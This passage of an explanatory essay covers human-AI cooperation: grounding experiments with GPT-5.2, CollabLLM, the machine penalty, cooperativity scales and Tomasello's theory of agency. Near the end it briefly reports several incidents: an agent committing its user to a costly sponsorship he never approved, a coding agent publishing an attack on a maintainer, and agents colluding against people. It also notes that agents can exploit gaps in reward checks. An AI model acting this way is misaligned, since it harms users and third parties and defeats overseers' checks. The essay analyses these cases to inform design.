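Some of these errors have little to do with cooperation, though. A model that misreads a screenshot would also fail if it worked alone. The researchers did not test how one model performs alone with all the information, so they can't say how much the need to cooperate lowered the scores. Models can also succeed without cooperating much. In the puzzle with abstract figures, the feedback shows how many figures are wrong, so a patient player could find the answer by elimination with little help from its partner.

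The advice has the same problem. It raised overall success to 70.5 percent, a statistically significant gain, although the gain wasn't significant on any single one of the four puzzles. Some of the advice concerned the partner, such as asking a question when something is unclear. But some of it, such as working by elimination and never resubmitting a failed answer, would help someone solving a puzzle alone. PARLEY therefore measures joint results and, less directly, cooperative behaviour. It doesn't test whether the models can form a joint goal, because the researchers wrote the goal into both sets of instructions.

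### Do language models check that they have understood?

Partners in such puzzles need common ground about what their words refer to, and psychologists call the process of building it grounding. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides grounding into steps that researchers can count in a transcript. For example, suppose Ana tells her partner to move the red piece. The partner asks which one (clarification), Ana says the one with three stripes (repair), and the partner moves it and asks what comes next (acceptance).

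Language models seem to take steps to establish common ground less often than people do. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues of logged conversations, some of them with Microsoft's Bing Chat. The models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and early grounding failures predicted trouble later in the conversation. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), models tend to carry on as if the common ground already existed.

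Zeng and colleagues ran an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them in writing. The other had to pick them out of 16 and put them in the same order, and could ask as many questions as needed. None of the baskets had an obvious name. Each of the 89 pairs did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The researchers told participants that their partner would be a person or an AI, but not which.

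| Director and partner | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words used to describe the baskets, per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Person and person** | +4.0 points | −36.6 |
| **Person and GPT-5.2** | −1.1 points (not significant) | −32.0 |
| **GPT-5.2 and person** | −15.3 points | −37.3 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5.2** | −5.3 points | −1.8 (not significant) |

Over repeated rounds, two people can shorten their descriptions and still become more accurate because they agree on names. "The wide one that looks a bit like a hat" becomes "the hat", and both remember why. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, its descriptions also became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 46 points between the first round and the last. Its descriptions kept fewer words from the round before, so the person often had to interpret a short label that the two had never agreed on.

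GPT-5.2 might have done better under a different study design. The researchers told it to be concise, which may explain some of the shortening, and turned off its extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly. Only 17 pairs had GPT-5.2 as the director and a person as the partner. Still, the people in those pairs could ask questions at any time, and this did not stop the decline.

How well AI models work with each other may not predict how well they work with people. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which partners took turns describing abstract figures for 50 rounds and learned after each choice whether it was right. Pairs of people and pairs of AI systems both improved, but mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more like a person. Two copies of a model may easily settle on labels that a person would not have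 chosen, just as the cooks trained by self-play all passed on the left.

AI systems can do well on a cooperative task without building common ground as people do. In 2025, Imai and colleagues had pairs of models play a game that involved matching pictures of baskets. The models were nearly as accurate as people, but they built common ground less efficiently and adapted their wording differently. The experiment is more informative than an accuracy score alone because it also measures wording. However, it only tests common ground about the baskets, not about a joint goal, because the experimenters had told each partner what to do.

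### Training a model to ask

Language models rarely ask questions partly because developers often train them on ratings of single replies. If a user requests a letter, a rater who sees only one reply will usually prefer a finished letter to a question about it. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on how the whole conversation was likely to turn out.

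For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program then scores each continuation roughly as

*S* + *E* − min(*λT*, 1),

where *S* is how well the conversation achieves the user's goal, *E* is a rating of engagement from another language model, and *T* is the amount of text the user has to read and write. The number *λ* sets how much length counts against the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. The reward for the reply is the average score of its continuations.

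Suppose Ana hasn't said whether her letter should complain or politely ask. If the model drafts it immediately, it has an even chance of guessing right. The conversation ends with a score of 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.3 if it's wrong, an average of 0.6. If asking Ana first leads to a score of 0.8, the model earns a higher reward by asking, even though a draft would have looked more helpful at that moment.

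Wu and colleagues first tested the trained model with GPT-4o mini playing the user. They report that it performed tasks 18.5 percent better on average than the best comparison, the original model with instructions to ask questions. That improvement is relative, and the absolute gains were small. For the version of the model that achieved it, the share of difficult maths problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, and the share of programming tests passed rose from 11 to 13 percent. Ratings of how interactive the model was rose much more, but the training had rewarded a similar rating. The instructions alone helped a little, but they also made the original model ask unnecessary questions.

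The researchers then had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or one trained in the usual way. People who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. This is better evidence than the simulations, since real users may behave differently from GPT-4o mini. The study shows that the model helped people more, but the goal was the user's throughout, as in an assistance game.

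Satisfaction is also an uncertain guide to quality. *Is That Clear?* suggests that people who have answered a model's questions may feel better understood and so check its answer less carefully, even when it contains errors. Researchers could test this by planting a mistake in the answer and comparing how often people notice it when the model does and doesn't ask a question first.

### How people treat a machine partner

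People can also cause cooperation to fail. In many experiments, they cooperated less with a partner they believed was a machine than with one they believed was human, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. Yasseri and colleagues cite studies by De Melo and colleagues (2016) and Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people were more willing to exploit machines than humans and felt less guilty about it.

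People can cooperate less with a good partner simply because they learn it is a machine. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing with a bot.

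*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025) describes an experiment in which 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as AI or human and assigned different genders. Yasseri and colleagues report that the assigned gender affected people's decisions to cooperate.

It is less clear that people who exploit a machine in these games are behaving badly. If nobody collects the machine's winnings, helping it benefits no one, and a player who would help any human may see no reason to give up money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differ drastically on this point. In some studies, a real person receives the machine's earnings. In others, participants learn that nobody does, or the instructions don't mention it.

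*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether incentives can remove the machine penalty. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in, so each does best by keeping everything, but if all four put in a token, each gets 1.6 back.

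All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about their partners. The table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the machine penalty, in tokens per round.

| What players could see or do | How much less they gave to supposed machines |
|---|---|
| **See only the total** | 2.4 to 4.0 |
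| **See what each player gave** | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| **Also pay to reward others** | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| **Also pay to punish others** | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| **Also pay to do either** | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each made people contribute more, but people who believed their partners were machines still gave less than people who believed their partners were human. When players could both reward and punish, the researchers no longer found a gap. People who believed they were playing with machines gave 1.8 tokens more than when they had only one of the two tools, while people who believed their partners were human did not give more.

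Makovi and colleagues later noticed a possible reason in their data. In groups with rewards only, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether they could get away with it. They didn't do this when punishment was also possible, even though players rarely punished anyone. The researchers call this explanation exploratory. The result itself also calls for some caution, because the interval reaches 2.3 tokens and so doesn't rule out a moderate penalty.

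In the same experiment, people who believed that only one or two of their three partners were machines gave as much as people who believed that all three were human. One possible explanation is that people mind cheating a person but not a machine, and a free rider in a mixed group still takes from at least one human. Tomasello's theory suggests another explanation, that people see a mixed group as a "we" but don't see it that way when all their partners are machines. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling players that a real person will collect the machines' earnings. If players then gave as much with all-machine partners as with human partners, concern for who gets the money would be enough to explain the original difference.

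All these games measure people's willingness to cooperate, and no AI system took part in the experiment by Makovi and colleagues. The games also put players in a conflict of interest, whereas someone who asks an assistant to improve a letter usually has nothing to gain by cheating it, but may hold back in other ways, such as not bothering to explain what the letter is for. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2024 study by McKee and colleagues in which people chose whether to continue with an artificial partner based partly on how warm and competent it seemed, not only on its performance. People therefore seem to apply partner choice to machines, although they mostly do not feel guilt toward them.

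### Asking people whether it felt like teamwork

Researchers can't easily compare how cooperative machines seem in different studies unless they ask the same questions. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, both with answers from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner during one task, for example that it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the respondent and the partner became a team and how much each contributed.

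Three studies with a total of 409 people tested the scales. In one, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints from their partner. Each student played with another person, with a program that followed rules taken from human play, and with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. On a valid scale, the person should score highest and the learning program lowest, because people find that program's style hard to read. Average cooperativity was 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learning program. The students found out what kind of partner they'd had after playing but before answering, so the label could have affected their answers, though it can't explain the large difference between the two programs.

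In another study, 182 people corrected encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. One version did only what the user wanted, while another also simplified the text without being asked. In the third study, 133 drivers of electric cars answered questions about Tesla's trip planner. Attig and colleagues used only the cooperativity scale in that study because they thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

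People's answers to the statements on each scale mostly agreed with one another, as they should if the statements measure the same thing. The exception was the part about the respondent's own contribution. In Hanabi, students gave themselves 4.5 to 4.7 on average whoever their partner was, so those answers may show how cooperative people like to think they are. The scales measure how cooperative a partner seems, and the researchers haven't yet compared either one with how well the pairs performed. A partner could score highly and still make the joint result worse.

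The questionnaire statements closest to Tomasello's idea of a joint goal worked worst. Two were about whether the respondent and the partner had put the shared goal before their own, and in Hanabi the answers to these fitted poorly with the answers to the rest. The researchers point out that the game gives both players the same goal, so they have no separate goals to put aside. The researchers also dropped a statement about whether the partner realised that the two had different approaches to the goal, partly because students were unsure how to answer it.

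Researchers could better tell whether an assistant treats a task as shared if each side also had something else to do. For example, they could tell an assistant to keep its messages short, have it agree with a person to finish a puzzle together, and then see whether it explains at length when the person gets stuck. They could compare this with an assistant that has the same instruction but has made no agreement. Developmental psychologists made a similar comparison with three-year-olds. If the agreement made no difference, the assistant's help would be evidence that it is helpful, but not that it treats the puzzle as a shared task.

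## Can an AI system be a partner, and should it be designed as one?

An assistant can treat a puzzle as a shared task only if it can have goals. On Tomasello's account, human ancestors had goals long before they shared any. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want more human-like AI could learn from how biological agents evolved. He describes distinct, increasingly complex kinds of agent on the line that led to humans, who then formed shared agencies and coordinated them through language. *The Evolution of Agency*, a summary of his theory, names four types. The first vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals became intentional agents, early apes became rational ones, and early humans added shared agency.

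If machines have to develop these abilities in the order they evolved, adding teamwork to a system that isn't yet an agent won't make it a partner. Machines may not have to, because engineers can start wherever they like, whereas evolution could only modify existing animals. The evolutionary order is still a reason to check whether today's systems have the earlier abilities.

### Prediction first, control afterwards

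According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), brains evolved to control behaviour, and they make predictions because predictions improve control. Developers of language-model agents start with prediction instead. They train a model to predict text, then connect it to software that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as one to run a program. The software, called the runtime, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The paper names the boundary between model and runtime after Descartes, who divided mind from body.

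Tomasello's criterion for agency is feedback control. *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, emptywheel's review of his book, compares this to a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and turns on the heating when it falls below a target. Tomasello's agents also make informed decisions and monitor their own behaviour.

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to build a page where members of her choir can sign up for concerts. The agent writes the page, runs a test, finds that the form rejects names with accents, and changes the code until the test passes. This is feedback control, and choosing between possible repairs looks like an informed decision. But the runtime, rather than the model, may contain the rules about when to try again, what to remember and when to ask permission, so the model and runtime together fit Tomasello's description better than the model alone.

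The boundary is also weakening. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long series of actions, so that the model itself learns when to stop and how to recover from a mistake.

It is less clear how well such systems monitor themselves. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) reviews evidence that apes notice when they are uncertain and sometimes look for more information before choosing. Ana's agent found its mistake because a test failed. If no test had included an accent, it would have had to suspect the problem on its own. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that models trained on records of other people's actions can write fluently about a task and still judge poorly what will work when they act. Training on their own actions reduces this weakness.

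Some researchers doubt that such systems are agents, because the systems' goals come from outside. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including planning, learning and autonomy. On this view, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little agency. They note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which mainly choose the steps, while natural agents can also change their final goals. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because animals don't choose all their goals either. A hungry ape, for example, didn't choose to want food, and Tomasello says that many or most of an animal's goals are products of evolution.

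The ape will starve if it fails, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a coding agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets real feedback about what "delete" means, but can't die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense. This difference matters more to Tomasello's theory than where the goals came from, because early humans became cooperative when their survival depended on working together.

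The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the comparison with individual agents. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), she calls large models "cultural technologies" that, like writing or libraries, give people access to what others have created. This describes well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it fits less well when the system runs a test and repairs its own code, which no library does. *Generative models of living development* distinguishes two kinds of agency. Researchers can show that a system coordinates sensing and action in pursuit of a goal, but they can't establish from its behaviour alone that it has a point of view of its own. Ana's agent has the first kind of agency, and whether it has the second is an open question.

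### A joint goal, one condition at a time

Ana and the coding agent can have a joint goal only if both have the goal of building the page together and this is common ground between them.

**Ana's goal.** Ana may just want the page, in which case she is using the agent as a tool. But she might want to work on it together with the agent, perhaps because she enjoys trying out ideas and seeing how it responds. She can have that goal whatever the agent is, although she may be wrong about what it is.

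**The agent's goal.** The agent aims to finish the page, since it keeps working until the tests pass. It is harder to show that it aims to build the page *with Ana*. Suppose she has said that she will write the welcome text herself. An agent that only aims to finish the page has a reason to write the text as soon as the code is ready, while one that aims to build it with her has a reason to leave the text to her or ask how it is going. An agent might also leave the text to her because it follows instructions literally, so researchers would need cases in which nobody had told the agent which parts to leave.

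**Common ground.** Ana and the agent have a written record of everything they have told each other, which is more than most human partners have. But the record can make information seem shared when only one of them has it. The model can use only what the runtime includes in its input. If the runtime shortens a long conversation and leaves out Ana's remark that the page mustn't show children's names, she will go on relying on a remark the model no longer has. She may also never read the long list of actions the agent has taken.

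Bratman adds that partners' subplans must mesh, and an AI agent can fail to meet this condition. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent pursued his goal by a means he had never accepted as part of the plan.

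A person and a coding agent working together therefore partly meet some of the conditions, and the second condition is the most doubtful. The pair falls further short of Gilbert's standard, because Ana can drop the project whenever she likes, and it would be strange to think she owed the agent an explanation.

### An illusion, and whether it matters

Yao argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep track of the task over many exchanges, as a partner would. Users then trust the agents and check their work less, as if user and agent shared a plan. In Yao's view, they don't share one, because current systems can't form we-intentions, make commitments or take part in genuine common knowledge.

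Yao's paper is a legal argument and does not test either half of this claim. It takes the idea that agents lack we-intentions from earlier philosophy, and the work it cites on users' excessive trust dates from 2012, long before anyone used such agents. Its cases show that people can lose track of what an agent is doing on their behalf, but not that these people believed they had a partner. Heyneman may have gone to bed because he thought his agent was a good tool.

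Another reply is that reliable behaviour is enough for practical purposes. Kate and Dan don't need the person who redoes their floors to share their goal. If Ana's agent always asks before it spends money, tells her when it is stuck and keeps to what they agreed, she gets most of what a partner would give her.

Yao's own proposal goes a long way towards this view. A court would not have to look inside the model. It would ask whether the developer had built four things into the system:

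- The agent gets confirmation before any act that is irreversible, costs significant money, has legal consequences or affects other people.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user wants.
- It keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before they run commands or connect to a network. Yao objects that such checks cover technical risks but may not cover a promise to pay for a sponsorship.

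Relying on behaviour is limited because people can only observe it in situations that have already come up. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit repairs and blog about the work, and did not review the post. The operator could have learned little from a long record of good repairs about how the agent would respond to rejection. A human colleague who shared the goal of improving the software would have had a reason not to attack the person maintaining it, even without a rule against it.

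So the source of an agent's behaviour matters more as its task becomes more open-ended. Permission checks may be enough for a sign-up page with a few clear risks, but for an agent that works alone for weeks, their designers would have to anticipate too much. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly argues that safety checks in the runtime can limit what a system does, but can't replace good goals once the model has learned to make most of the decisions itself.

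### What kept human partners cooperative

According to Tomasello and his colleagues, early humans were reliable partners partly because they shared goals and partly because they had reasons to keep cooperating when they were tempted not to. The table pairs five of these reasons with their closest counterparts in AI design, which are inferences from the human case, not findings about AI.

| What sustained human cooperation | Closest counterpart in AI | What is missing |
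|---|---|---|
| **A stake in the partner** | The company's income from its users | The system itself loses nothing if the user does badly |
| **Partner choice** | Users change products; developers drop versions that do badly | The system usually can't choose its users |
| **Reputation** | Ratings, test results and reports of incidents | A new version can keep the old name |
| **Obligation** | Built-in rules, permission checks and legal liability | Only people and companies can owe compensation |
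| **Leave-taking** | Telling the user that it is stopping, and handing over unfinished work | Very little |

The first counterpart could mislead people most. In the stakeholder model, a forager gains from keeping a partner able to hunt, but not from everything that is good for the partner. Similarly, a company that charges Ana every month gains when she keeps using its agent, but gains nothing if she learns to build pages herself, and may lose her as a customer. Instead of relying on that stake, developers can reward the system directly for what benefits the user, as in an assistance game, but they must then measure that benefit correctly.

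Obligation works between people partly because a protest can change the offender. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes experiments in which three-year-olds objected more to a partner who deliberately abandoned a joint task than to one who didn't know how it worked. If Ana objects to what her agent has done, it may behave differently for the rest of the conversation. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, such feedback changes the model itself only if developers use the record for further training. Otherwise Ana may have to make the same complaint next week. An agent that stored her complaint and consulted it before the next job would be more like a partner who had learned from it.

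Leave-taking is the easiest for an AI agent to copy. Three-year-olds protest less when a partner takes leave than when the partner just walks off. An agent can give notice without feeling any commitment, and the notice is still useful because Ana knows that the page isn't finished and what remains to be done. Cohen and Levesque already require part of this in their rule that a team member must tell the others when a goal has become impossible.

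None of these mechanisms guarantees that cooperation benefits everyone. AI agents can also cooperate with one another against people's wishes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported this in August 2026 after studying the agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face.

### Does choosing systems that seem cooperative produce ones that are?

Developers and users imitate partner choice more directly than any other mechanism, because they keep the systems they like working with. Tomasello and his colleagues think partner choice favoured humans who really cared about cooperating. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* says that people want a good reputation, but also adopt their group's values and want to live up to them in their own eyes.

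The same result is less certain for AI. Suppose half of the available systems are reliable, meaning they always cooperate, and the other half cooperate only where users can see the difference. Users who choose systems that seem cooperative will choose both kinds equally often, so the share of reliable systems stays at 50 percent. Now suppose developers add hidden checks, each of which removes 30 percent of the remaining unreliable systems and none of the reliable ones. After one check, 59 percent of the remaining systems are reliable, and after five, 86 percent are.

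This calculation assumes that developers use the checks only to reject systems. If they also train on the results, a system can improve its score by learning what the checks test. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that training for outcomes can teach agents to exploit gaps in a reward or in the runtime's checks. The hidden checks would then catch fewer unreliable systems as scores rose.

Early foragers lived with their partners and saw them tired, hungry and frightened, in situations nobody had designed as tests. Barclay's model suggests that even then, partner choice mainly rewards help that others can see. Users see much less of an AI agent than a forager saw of a hunting partner, so there is less reason to expect that choosing agents that seem cooperative will be enough to ensure that they are. Developers could see more of an agent's behavior by inspecting complete records of its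 ordinary work, including failed attempts that users never see.

### Which roles suit an AI system?

Even an AI system that cooperates reliably would not suit every kind of partnership. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that what counts as cooperative depends on the relationship. They distinguish four functions of relationships: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. For instance, a boss may give an employee orders, but the employee may not give the boss orders, and neither rule applies between friends.

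In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss personal matters and suggests seeking help elsewhere. This would look like a fault in a program that screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Somebody has to decide what the chatbot is a partner for before it makes much sense to ask whether it is a good one.

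Earp and colleagues also ask how AI systems differ from the people who usually fill these roles. The systems don't get tired, and they probably have no conscious experience. A third party, the provider, also shapes their interactions with users. The researchers accept that AI can be more available and more consistent than a person in some roles, but they warn that it may encourage unhealthy dependence, or expectations that people then carry over to one another. For example, somebody used to a helper that is always available and never wants anything in return may start to find human friends disappointing.

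These differences suggest that AI suits roles in which the help itself is what matters, though Earp and colleagues don't put it this way. A coding assistant does its job if Ana's code works, and a tutor does its job if she learns, whether or not either cares about her. A friend's sympathy is worth having partly because the friend cares about her and gives her time they could spend on other things. An AI companion may still comfort her, but it offers less of what she would want from a friend, and its provider may profit from her attachment.

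Making an AI system more of a partner also involves a trade-off. A system more like a natural agent would make more of its own decisions about what to remember, when to stop and when to ask. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, such systems would probably cope better with changing situations but be harder to constrain and inspect. The paper contrasts them with "bounded services", which plan, check or advise while people keep the power to act. With these services, the risk is that people can come to follow advice without thinking.

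Designers can copy many of a partner's duties without giving a system that much independence. Ana's agent can tell her what it has done, leave her part of the work to her, ask before it makes a promise in her name and warn her before it stops. Designers should be more careful about making her feel that she has duties in return. In an experiment by Jared Vasil and Tomasello, three-year-olds were more likely to take leave of an adult before abandoning an activity when the adult had merely described it as something "we" were doing. Adults may not react to a chatbot as children react to an adult, but an assistant that keeps writing "we" could make some users reluctant to end the conversation.
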